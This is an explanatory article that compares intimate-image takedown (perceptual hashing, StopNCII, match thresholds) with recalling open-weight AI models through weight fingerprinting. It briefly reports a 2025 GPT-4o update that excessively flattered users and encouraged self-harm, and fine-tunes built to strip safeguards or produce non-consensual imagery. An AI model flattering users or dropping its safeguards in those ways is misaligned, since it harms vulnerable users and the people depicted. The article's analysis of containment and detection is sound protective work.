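# What intimate image takedown systems show about recalling released AI models

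## Intimate image abuse, open model weights and what recall means

Takedown systems for intimate images are the tools, rules and agreements that websites use to find and delete sexual pictures and videos posted without the consent of the person shown. They exist because digital files are easy to copy and hard to recall. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they publish models as files that anyone can download. If such a model proves harmful, the developer can delete the original but not the copies on other people's machines. Image takedown has been going on for years, while recalls of AI models have hardly begun, so the image record offers some evidence of what would happen if a company or a government tried to recall a released model.

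### Non-consensual intimate imagery

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images or videos of a person, real or AI-made, shared without that person's consent. A former partner may post a private photograph, a voyeur may share a secret recording, or a stranger may make and share a fake image. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes apps that turn one ordinary photograph into a fake nude within minutes. Many researchers prefer the wider term "image-based sexual abuse", which also covers secret filming and threats to share images.

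*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the wider definition in a mid-2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 22.6% reported experiencing such abuse at least once. Men and women reported it at similar rates, but women reported greater harm.

The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline reports intimate images to websites on behalf of adults who ask for help. According to Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, 98.9% of the images it reported in 2025 were of women. Men contacted the helpline nearly as often as women, but more than half of them (53.3%) came about sextortion, in which a criminal gang records a sexual video call and threatens to send it to the victim's contacts unless he pays. Only 12% of the men said someone had shared their images, compared with 30.3% of the women. Clients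 of both sexes described lost work, broken relationships and worsening mental health, and the helpline logged 50 reports of suicidal thoughts in the year.

In evidence for *Non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024), the broadcaster Georgia Harrison told the UK Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee how a video of her had spread. In 2020 a former partner filmed her without her knowledge, and the same evening she saw him send the footage to someone over WhatsApp. She made him retract it. Six months later a fan in the United States sent her a screenshot. By then the video had been on the man's paid subscription account for at least a month. When she asked her followers where they had seen it, about 100 people sent her evidence. It was on several pornography sites and circulating in WhatsApp groups.

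Images of the helpline's clients were similarly scattered. General pornography sites made up 26.8% of the places where the images had appeared, and private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6%.

### Model weights and the files people make from them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. The output depends on the model's weights, a long series of numbers set by training the model on a great many examples. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes two ways to offer a model. A developer can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people send requests to them. Or it can offer an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download. A person who has the weights can run the model on a home computer or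 a rented server without dealing with the developer again.

A base model is the general model from the first, expensive round of training. People rarely leave it unchanged. A fine-tune is a version someone makes by training the model further on new data, which takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. The data may be text in a language the original handled badly, or examples that teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

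A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a base model to teach it a person, a style or a task. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning alters a matrix W directly. The LoRA method leaves W alone, trains two much thinner matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The adapter does nothing without its base model, but it is small enough to share almost as easily as a video.

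Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many home computers. The smaller version behaves much like the larger one, but its file is entirely different. Users can also merge several models into one, again without new training data.

People share all these files on model hubs, websites where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the best known. Each model has its own page with a description and the files, so a hub hosts models roughly as a video site hosts videos. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone.

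Ding and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned open-weight image models into tens of thousands of variants designed to produce NCII, most of it of women. After an image is removed, the variant that made it can still make more. Ding and Suresh (2025) therefore argue in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that measures aimed only at distribution leave survivors with an endless supply of new images to report. Among text models, Casper and colleagues count thousands of variants that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A request to recall "a model" may therefore concern a base model from a famous developer or an adapter that an anonymous user made in an afternoon.

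### Withdrawal and recall

Product safety law has long separated taking goods off the shelves from getting them back from people's homes, and the EU's AI Act applies the same distinction to AI. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies after a system has reached its deployers, the people and bodies who use it, and is any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. For open weights, withdrawal means stopping further supply of a model, and recall means getting back or disabling the copies that users already have. A hub that deletes a model's page has withdrawn the model there, but the deletion doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

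The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because users never hold a copy. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have taken back in the same way, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

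The Act's wording fits open weights only loosely. The European Commission's *Article 93* empowers the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. But Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products, and not for the models inside them. The marked-up text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendment left both definitions unchanged. The definition of recall also depends on the definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist with a model on a home computer therefore seems to fall outside the definition of recall, and hobbyists make up a good part of the users of image models. Withdrawal and recall are also both defined by what a measure aims to do, so a provider that asked every known user to delete a file would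 have carried out a recall in the Act's sense even if nobody complied.

Image takedown has consisted almost entirely of withdrawal. In a later session before the Women and Equalities Committee, *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024), Mortimer described a man who was convicted after sharing a woman's intimate images. After the case, the police rang the victim to say that they had to return his devices with the images still on them.

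The UK has since legislated for something closer to a recall. Under section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a court can make an image deletion order requiring an offender to delete images irrecoverably, as far as is reasonably practicable, and to take them down from any internet service. Failing to comply without a reasonable excuse carries up to five years in prison. The section was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent. An order binds only one convicted offender and covers only what that person possesses or controls, so it does not require recipients of the images to delete their copies.

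### The steps of containment

Containment is how much a measure reduces the availability or use of copied content everywhere, not only on the site that removed it. Containing an image or a model requires six steps.

| Step | For an intimate image | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a copy | Match a cropped, resized or re-encoded version to the original | Match a quantised, merged or further fine-tuned version to its parent |
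| Notify the host | The person shown, or a helpline, finds each copy and reports it | A developer, regulator or member of the public finds each model page and reports it |
| Remove it | The site deletes the post | The hub deletes the files |
| Block re-uploads | The site checks new uploads against known images | The hub checks new uploads against known models |
| Reach other hosts | Other social networks, pornography sites, messaging services | Other hubs, file-sharing services, peer-to-peer networks |
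| Reach private copies | Phones, cloud accounts, chat histories | Home computers, company servers, rented machines |

Recall means reaching private copies, and withdrawal means everything above that in the table. Two other terms describe how much a host does. Under notice-and-takedown, a host removes an item only after someone reports it. Under stay-down, it also blocks later uploads of items it has removed.

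Most of the steps depend on recognition. A site cannot block an image, or warn another site about it, unless its software can match a new upload to it. For images, much of this matching uses perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from how a picture looks. Notification depends more on people, and Ding and Suresh object that it puts the burden on survivors, many of whom lack the money, time or emotional strength for a long series of takedown requests, or do not want to report at all. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 30.9% of victims had neither reported the abuse nor told anyone about it.

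A failure at a late step can also undo the earlier work. Mortimer told the committee that some site operators build their whole business on sharing and resharing this material and have no interest in answering her, and that a very small number of surviving images is enough to restart circulation. Image takedown and model recall may succeed or fail at different steps, so they have to be compared step by step. For example, a model might be easier than a photograph to keep off the large hosts but just as hard to get back from a private disk.

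### Three measures of success

People who say that a takedown system "works" may mean that it removes many items, that it shortens the time items stay online, or that it reduces their total availability. A system can do very well on one of these measures and fail on another.

The number of items removed is the easiest measure to count and the one that organisations usually publish. The Revenge Porn Helpline reported 20,841 images for people who contacted it in 2025 and a further 4,165 for older cases, and Mortimer gives a removal rate of over 94%. That is a remarkable rate for a small organisation that has to persuade websites all over the world, but it still leaves as many as 1,500 images in place. David Wright, the chief executive of the helpline's parent organisation SWGfL, described an earlier case to the committee in November 2024, in which the helpline had reported 162,000 images that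 one man extorted from more than 200 victims. About 97.5% had been removed, but almost three years after his sentencing about 4,000 were still online, and anyone in the UK could open them.

The rate also covers only images that somebody found and reported. The helpline received just 63 reports about synthetic sexual images in 2025, but Mortimer does not take this as a sign that they are rare, since victims often do not know that such images of them exist.

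Delay matters because people keep copying a file while a report is pending. Some platforms answered Harrison's reports with an automated promise to reply within four to six days. By then, she said, everyone a victim knows has heard about the video, whereas a response in the first 24 hours might still have stopped it from spreading. Delay also matters for a popular model. A model downloaded 3 million times a month would be downloaded about 400,000 more times during a four-day delay. Many of those would be repeat downloads by the same users or by automated systems, but one person willing to share the file is enough to keep it in circulation.

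Victims and regulators care most about total availability, which is also the hardest thing to measure. Removing many items doesn't necessarily reduce availability by a similar amount, as the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for AI-made NCII, shows. The site shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing NCII a federal crime. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts there, so the closure removed a large amount of material. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other forums week by week and used the traffic in each forum's other pornographic genres to estimate how much AI-made NCII people would have posted without the closure or the House vote. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate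 on all three forums, and new posts and requests rose.

No removal statistic shows such displacement, in which activity moves to another site after one site removes it or closes. The finding is limited because the increase on one of the forums began before the shutdown, and the study cannot separate the effect of the closure from that of the law and counted posts rather than viewers. It still rules out a large and lasting fall in posting on those three forums, two of which already held more of this material than MrDeepfakes had.

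A hub can easily report how many of a model's pages it has deleted and how long each one stayed up. Measuring the model's total availability would require counting the copies on other hubs, the fine-tunes and quantised versions under other names, and the files on private machines. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers already find it hard to track where open-weight models go and what people do with them. Any estimate will have to rely on indirect signs, such as new uploads and requests on the remaining sites, the kind of evidence Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected for images.

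## How platforms recognise copies of an image

To block known images, a website has to compare every new upload with them. Passing the images between companies would spread them further, so companies exchange hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file. StopNCII, a tool that Meta and the charity SWGfL developed for adults, uses this method. A woman who fears that someone will post a photograph of her selects it on her phone or computer, and the tool computes the hash there. StopNCII then passes the hash to participating companies, which check their users' uploads against it. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the photograph never leaves her device.

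### Exact and approximate matching

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. Child protection organisations commonly use MD5, which produces a 128-bit hash, to find identical files, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Cole (2026) explains in *Similarity at scale* that designers want small changes to have large effects so that nobody can learn about a file from its hash. Two different files almost never share an MD5 hash by accident, so a match is strong evidence that the files are identical, but MD5 will miss a copy that differs by even one bit.

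Copies on the internet usually differ by far more than that. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, note that re-encoding a file, resizing it, taking a screenshot of it or just uploading it to a platform breaks any link that depends on the exact bytes. The same photograph on two websites may therefore have unrelated MD5 codes.

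A perceptual hash is a code based on how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar codes. *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example of a 25-digit code. Each digit is 1 or 0, depending on whether one part of the picture is brighter or darker than average. Compressing the picture hardly changes which parts are brighter than average, so the code stays the same or nearly so.

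PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, uses a more elaborate version of this idea. According to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material), the software turns the picture grey, divides it into blocks, assigns numbers to each block and joins the numbers together. The result is 1,152 bits long. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, analyses the picture as a set of waves and produces a 256-bit code. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older algorithm, pHash, as the inspiration for PDQ. StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs and MD5 for videos.

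### How PDQ works

Meta's documentation for PDQ describes the steps below. pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), an independent programmer's version of the algorithm, follows them and quotes parts of the original.

1. Shrink the picture so that neither side is longer than 512 pixels.
2. Replace the colours of each pixel with one brightness value: 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
3. Blur the result and average it down to a grid of 64 by 64 values.
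4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, and keep the strengths of 256 coarse patterns.
5. Find the median of those 256 strengths. Write a 1 for each strength above it and a 0 for each of the others.

The fourth step does most of the work. If p(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is, apart from a scaling factor,

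F(u, v) = Σ p(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128)

where the sum runs over all 4,096 squares of the grid. Low values of u and v describe broad areas of light and dark, such as a pale body against a dark sofa. High values describe fine texture, which compression damages most. PDQ keeps 16 low frequencies in each direction, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 strengths and so 256 bits.

The software also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. A nearly blank picture has almost no pattern, so tiny variations decide which strengths fall above the median. Meta recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less, according to the notes for another version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev.

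### Hamming distance and the match threshold

To compare two perceptual hashes, software counts the places in which they differ. This count is the Hamming distance. Take two codes of 16 bits:

1011 0010 1100 0101

1011 0110 1100 0101

The two codes differ only in the sixth place, so their distance is 1. The code 0010 1110 0101 1100 differs from the first in 8 of its 16 places, as expected for an unrelated picture, since two random bits agree half the time.

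A site then chooses a threshold, the largest distance that it will treat as a match. According to the notes on pkg.go.dev, Meta recommends 31 or less for PDQ, about 12% of the 256 bits. The same proportion of a 16-bit code would allow one difference, so the first two codes above would match and the third would not. But in another passage of its documentation, Meta leaves the choice to the system's designer and suggests "30, 20, or less".

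Cole gives the PDQ distances for several altered versions of one picture. Compressing it to a fifth of its file size changed 2 bits. Making it 75% smaller changed 10, adding noise to 40% of the pixels changed 14, and cropping it by 10 pixels changed 18. All four would count as matches under Meta's threshold. A picture with a completely different structure was 120 bits away.

That leaves a wide gap between 31 and 120. A site could raise its threshold to catch more heavily altered copies, but it would also flag more unrelated pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this trade-off on a registry of 98,985 product photographs from online shop listings. They altered 2,000 of the registered pictures in 35 ways and searched for the originals, then did the same with pictures outside the registry, for which any match was an error. With a strict PDQ threshold, they correctly matched 48.1% of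 the altered copies and wrongly matched 134 of 26,820 outside pictures. A looser threshold raised the correct matches to 55.9% and the wrong ones to 2,565. In both runs, a second program also had to find at least 12 corresponding points in the two pictures, so the threshold alone would have produced more wrong matches.

### Why false matches happen

If the bits of a hash were independent coin tosses, false matches would hardly exist. The chance that two unrelated 256-bit codes differ in at most 31 places would be

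P = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸

where C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of 256. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with a million hashes could run for the age of the universe without expecting a single error. By the same formula, a site could accept codes that differed in as many as 89 places and still make fewer than one error per million comparisons.

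The codes of unrelated pictures often agree on many bits because the pictures share a layout. Many portraits have a light shape in the middle and a dark background, and many landscape photographs are bright at the top. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI models, reports this problem from using a 64-bit pHash to remove duplicates. Some groups of pictures whose codes differed by a single bit had nothing in common except their colours and rough layout. If the bits were random and independent, two codes would be that close only about 3.5 times in 10¹⁸ comparisons.

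Near-copies cause even more trouble. In the shop photographs, the same artwork appeared on phone cases for different models, and the same ring appeared with different stones. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed most such pairs before their main test. When they left them in and still allowed only 1% of outside pictures to match, they needed a stricter threshold, which cut PDQ's detection rate from 49.5% to 21.4%. The effect may be smaller for a list of intimate images, because most people's private photographs contain fewer near-copies than a catalogue.

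The number of false matches also grows with the length of the list. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match and the list holds N hashes, an innocent upload will produce Np false matches on average. At one false match per ten million comparisons, a list of a million hashes would produce one for every ten innocent uploads.

Most uploads are innocent, so even a small error rate can produce more false matches than genuine ones. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that keeps a hash list of known child sexual abuse imagery, runs a matching service for smaller platforms. IWF's *Image Intercept* reports that the service compared 12,607,541 files in 2025, with 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one in 770. If 1% of the other files had matched wrongly, reviewers would have had to clear about 126,000 false alarms.

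### Which edits break a match

Kazempourradi and colleagues also recorded how often PDQ's closest match was the correct original, without applying any threshold. The table gives their results and the probable reasons for them.

| Edit | PDQ's result | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, resizing, brightness changes | Almost every copy found | Broad areas of light and dark stay where they are |
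| Added noise | 100% found | The noise mostly affects fine detail, which PDQ discards |
| Crop that keeps 70% of each side | 0% found | Everything that remains moves within the frame |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 0% found | Shapes no longer line up with the same wave patterns |
| Border of 25% | Fails | The picture shrinks inside a larger frame |
| Picture pasted into a screenshot layout or another photograph | 0% found | Most of the frame now shows something else |
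| Mirroring | Fails unless software also checks mirrored versions | Half of the wave patterns change sign |

PDQ therefore works well on pictures that people have simply reposted, but badly on those whose frame has changed. A crop that keeps 70% of each side removes about half the area, far more than Cole's 10 pixels. PhotoDNA-style hashes have a similar weakness because cropping shifts the grid of blocks, as *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) explains.

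Mirroring is easier to deal with. In the formula above, reversing the picture from left to right multiplies F(u, v) by −1 whenever u is odd, which flips about 128 of the 256 bits. The mirrored copy's hash is then as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. But the change is predictable, so software can compare the upload in all eight combinations of quarter-turns and mirroring. This raised PDQ's overall detection rate from 49.5% to 54.6%, at a threshold with about one false match per ten million comparisons.

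Neither figure measures what share of intimate images PDQ catches on a real website. Each is an average over edits that the researchers chose, many of them severe, and all the pictures showed products. The researchers did not test PhotoDNA. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) does cover PhotoDNA, but mainly examines deliberate attacks. For ordinary edits, it relies on earlier findings that many change less than 10% of a hash, while the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by more than 30%. The newer results for crops and rotations show that this pattern does not hold for many common edits. People can also deliberately alter a picture so that it no longer matches, sometimes without any visible change.

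Trained neural networks do better on crops. A network called SSCD found 98% of the copies that PDQ missed entirely at the 70% crop, and the best network in the benchmark detected 75.5% of all altered copies. Computing costs are no obstacle, at one to three dollars or less per million pictures. But several of the strongest networks were trained on data licensed only for non-commercial research.

The networks' codes also carry a privacy risk, which matters more for intimate images than for shop photographs. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct small pictures from stored codes. Reconstructions from the networks' longer codes had recognisable colours, layout and type of object. Searching 5,000 pictures with these reconstructions found the original in up to 1.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for PDQ and 0.02% by chance. A list that caught more cropped copies might therefore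 reveal more about the people in the pictures if somebody stole it.

For now, users of StopNCII have to work around the limits of its hashes. The *FAQ* warns that the original hash may miss a picture after someone crops it or adds a filter, and that the edited version needs its own hash. It also advises anyone who has only a screenshot to trim the border without cutting into the picture, which fits the benchmark's result for borders.

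### Video

Videos get much weaker protection because StopNCII uses MD5 for them. If someone shortens a clip by a second, or a platform compresses it again on upload, the hash no longer matches. The *FAQ* suggests also hashing a few screenshots of the video, since most videos appear online with a thumbnail picture. However, a screenshot's hash can only match a picture that shows nearly the same frame, not the video itself.

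Moderation tools commonly use MD5. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)* describes software that checks uploads against lists of NCII and other banned material, again using PDQ for images and MD5 for video. The page presents both algorithms as perceptual and able to match files reliably even after slight changes, but that can only be true of PDQ.

One perceptual hash for video, vPDQ, computes a PDQ hash for individual frames, so a longer video has a longer hash. Facebook's documentation for the matching software says it leaves out vPDQ partly because the hashes vary in length and a complete search needs them in several formats. It also says that platforms need large dedicated teams to match video at high volume.

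Better video matching would still miss many altered copies. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, vPDQ detected 57.7% of altered five-second clips. It detected none of the clips after they were cropped to half their width and height. MD5 would miss nearly all of the altered clips because it matches only identical files. vPDQ also wrongly matched 3.2% of clips from outside the registry, but that figure comes from only 20 source clips and could be far off.

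### Images that nobody has hashed

A hash list can only find pictures that somebody has already added to it. StopNCII requires the person shown to have a copy, so it can't help with a photograph that only the abuser has, as Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* notes. Victims of secret filming are often in this position. A victim of sextortion may have only a few screenshots of the recorded call, and hashing those may do nothing to stop the video.

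AI-made images make this new-image problem worse. StopNCII accepts sexual deepfakes, but again only if the person shown knows about the file and has a copy. Hashing one fake blocks only that picture and close copies of it. Another fake with the same face but a different pose and background will usually have a very different hash.

The shop photographs offer a rough test of this. Kazempourradi and colleagues took 1,000 other photographs of products that were already in the registry and found that PDQ almost never confused them with the registered ones. That suits a shop catalogue, where each photograph should keep its own record, but it means that someone with many deepfakes of her in circulation needs a new hash for each new picture.

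StopNCII takes only nude or sexual images, so it would not accept the ordinary photograph from which an app made a fake nude. A hash of that photograph might match the fake, because the app often keeps the pose and background, but it would also flag every harmless copy of the original. Image classifiers, AI systems that recognise types of content, can detect nudity in a picture that is not on any list, but they do not establish who the person is or whether she agreed to the posting.

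### Encrypted messages

StopNCII does not cover most private messaging. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a picture and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company carrying the message never has a picture to hash. The *FAQ* says the service works only on public-facing parts of platforms, such as posts and stories, which excludes places like the WhatsApp groups where Georgia Harrison's video circulated.

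A phone could compute the hash before it encrypts the picture. Apple proposed this for detecting child sexual abuse imagery on its devices, using NeuralHash, a 96-bit perceptual hash it released in 2021. Madden and colleagues recount that the proposal drew widespread criticism over privacy and security. Whoever controls the list of hashes to match would decide which images every phone looks for, and the phone's owner could not check what those images were because the list contains only hashes.

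### Consent and human review

Even a correct match shows only that two pictures look alike. An image has the same hash whether the person in it posted it herself or a former partner posted it without asking. Some people publish intimate pictures of themselves on one site and object when someone copies them to another, but the copies have the same hashes as the originals.

StopNCII requires the submitter to be the person in the image and the image to be intimate, but it receives only the hash, so it can't look at the image to check. A malicious or mistaken user could submit the hash of a news photograph. The platform that finds a match is therefore the first to see what the picture shows.

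The *FAQ* says in one answer that partner platforms remove a matching image, and in others that they first review it under their own policies. SWGfL also says that a match goes to moderation, and that the platform acts if the image violates its policy. Review catches false matches and misuse of the list, but it delays removal and a stranger may see the victim's picture.

Many companies also have people verify matches to child sexual abuse imagery. Those reviewers have an easier task because a child's consent is irrelevant. When a picture shows an adult, reviewers can confirm that it is sexual but can seldom tell whether the person agreed to its publication. A site that bans all nudity can delete the picture anyway, but a pornography site must decide how far to trust the hash list, usually without knowing who submitted the hash, because StopNCII does not ask for names.

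## How copies of a model can be recognised

A model hub can recognise an unchanged weight file with a cryptographic hash, just as a photo site can recognise an unchanged picture. A common choice is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code. When a hub deletes a model, it can keep its code and reject the same file if anyone uploads it again, even under a new name. The check takes little compute, and the hub doesn't have to keep a copy of the deleted model.

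Exact matching would catch plain re-uploading, because an unaltered file has the same SHA-256 code on every hub. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users archived more than 5,000 deepfake models and uploaded them to Hugging Face after they were removed elsewhere. *MONET*, a study of image models made for harmful services (unrelated to the image collection of the same name), reports that some hubs also copy model pages, and sometimes the files, from other hubs.

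### Why ordinary changes defeat exact matching

People often alter model files, usually for innocent reasons. Suppose one unit of a network has the weights 0.52, −0.31, 0.08 and 0.77. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, so inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.75. The table shows how three common changes affect the weights and the output.

| Version | Weights | Output |
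|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52, −0.31, 0.08, 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 0.55, −0.33, 0.11, 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Lightly fine-tuned | 0.52, −0.31, 0.09, 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Merged with another fine-tune | 0.51, −0.30, 0.09, 0.78 | 0.78 |

The quantised version stores each weight as a whole number of steps of 0.11 (here 5, −3, 1 and 7). The merged version averages the original's weights with those of a related model (0.50, −0.29, 0.10 and 0.79). All four versions behave almost identically, but none of the altered ones would match the original's SHA-256 code. In a real model, changing one weight among billions prevents a match, as does saving the same weights in another file format.

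A hub could add the hash of every altered version it finds, much as users of StopNCII have to hash each edited photograph separately. But anyone with the original can make a new version in minutes, and the hub could add that version's hash only after it had been uploaded.

### Comparing weights instead of files

A weight fingerprint is a measurement of a model's weights or internal activity that shows which model it descends from. It does for models roughly what a perceptual hash does for pictures. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between fingerprints that researchers can read from any finished model and fingerprints that a developer has to embed before release. Embedded fingerprints can't help identify a model that was released without one. A useful fingerprint has to stay similar when people fine-tune or compress the model, and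 differ between unrelated models.

Most of this research is meant to protect developers from copying rather than the public from harm. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which the team behind a model called Llama3-V built it on another group's model without saying so. After outsiders noticed, the team admitted it and withdrew Llama3-V.

The obvious way to compare two models is to line up their weights and measure how similar they are. This can fail completely because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Take a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Matrix A holds the weights going into the hidden units, with one column per unit, and matrix B holds the weights coming out of them, with one row per unit:

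```
A = [  3   1 ]      B = [ 2   0 ]
    [ −1   2 ]          [ 1   1 ]
```

With inputs of 1 and 2, the first hidden unit computes 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1 and the second computes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The outputs are then 1 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 7 and 1 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. Now swap the two hidden units, which means swapping the columns of A and the rows of B:

```
A′ = [ 1   3 ]      B′ = [ 1   1 ]
     [ 2  −1 ]           [ 2   0 ]
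```

The hidden units now compute 5 and 1, and the outputs are 5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7 and 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5, exactly as before. Real networks also apply a simple function to each hidden value, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, but this makes no difference because the function treats every unit alike. If P is the matrix that reorders the units and σ is that function, then

σ(xAP) · P⁻¹B = σ(xA) · B

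for any input x. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, prove similar results for the other main parts of a language model.

A and A′ nevertheless look almost unrelated when compared directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical matrices and near 0 for unrelated ones. For A and A′ it is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 1 × 2 − 2 × 1) / 15 = 0.13.

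The swap doesn't change the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input. For inputs of length 1, A's outputs range in length from 2.19 to 3.19, and those two extremes are its singular values. A′ has the same two because reordering the numbers in an output doesn't change its length.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a fingerprint. From each layer they take one matrix, find its 128 largest singular values and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. They then compute

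f = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix does most of its stretching. For matrix A, the shares are 0.59 and 0.41 and f is 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. Averaging f over eight groups of neighbouring layers gives eight numbers for the whole model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their sets of eight.

He and colleagues tried this on 29 pairs of language models. Related models, such as a base model and its fine-tunes, scored at least 0.97, and unrelated models scored at most 0.23. Quantised versions scored at least 0.91, as did pruned versions, which have had weights or whole layers deleted to make them smaller. One pruned model had lost 6 of its 32 layers.

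### What each kind of fingerprint needs

Checking a parameter-based fingerprint like this one requires the weight file but not running the model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these fingerprints from those based on a model's internal activity or on its behaviour.

| Kind | What it compares | Access needed | Main cost | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
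| Parameter-based | The weights | The weight file | Calculations on large matrices | Extensive retraining or pruning |
| Activation-based | Internal numbers while the model processes test inputs | Usually the weight file | Running the model, often on a few hundred inputs | Unrelated models can look alike |
| Behavioural | Answers or pictures | Only permission to send requests | Producing and checking many outputs | Results vary with the prompts and output settings |

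A hub holds the files, so it can use any of the three. Behavioural fingerprints matter more when a company keeps its weights private and offers a model through a website. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test for this situation, which uses a service's pictures to judge whether its model is a known base model, a LoRA adaptation of that model or an independent model. After a recall, a regulator could use this test to check whether a company was still running the recalled model under another name. But if the model produces abusive images, the investigator would have to be careful about what to request.

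None of the three methods will reliably catch a model trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers. Such a model contains none of the original's weights, but it may have much of the behaviour that prompted the recall.

### Results under fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging

Tang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They collected eight versions of each of seven language model families, including chat models, fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies. They tested six fingerprints, five from earlier work and one of their own, TrFP. They compared 14 source models with the 56 versions, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and counted any score of 0.5 or more as a match.

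| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs rejected | Size for Llama-2-7b (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, directly | 91.7% | 100% | 26,703 |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 100% | 384 |
| REEF | Activations at one layer | 100% | 0% | 3.1 |
| CREF | Responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% | 0.008 |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% | 0.7 |
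| TrFP | Changes in activations from layer to layer | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |

The PCS figures leave out the quantised models, whose weights it can't compare directly with the originals.

REEF would be useless as a filter at this threshold, since every unrelated pair scored as a match. These false matches arise partly because REEF typically uses 200 test texts, while a model may produce thousands of numbers for each text. With 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per text, the standard similarity measure gives 0.976 even for two sets of random numbers. A corrected formula lowers this to 0.001.

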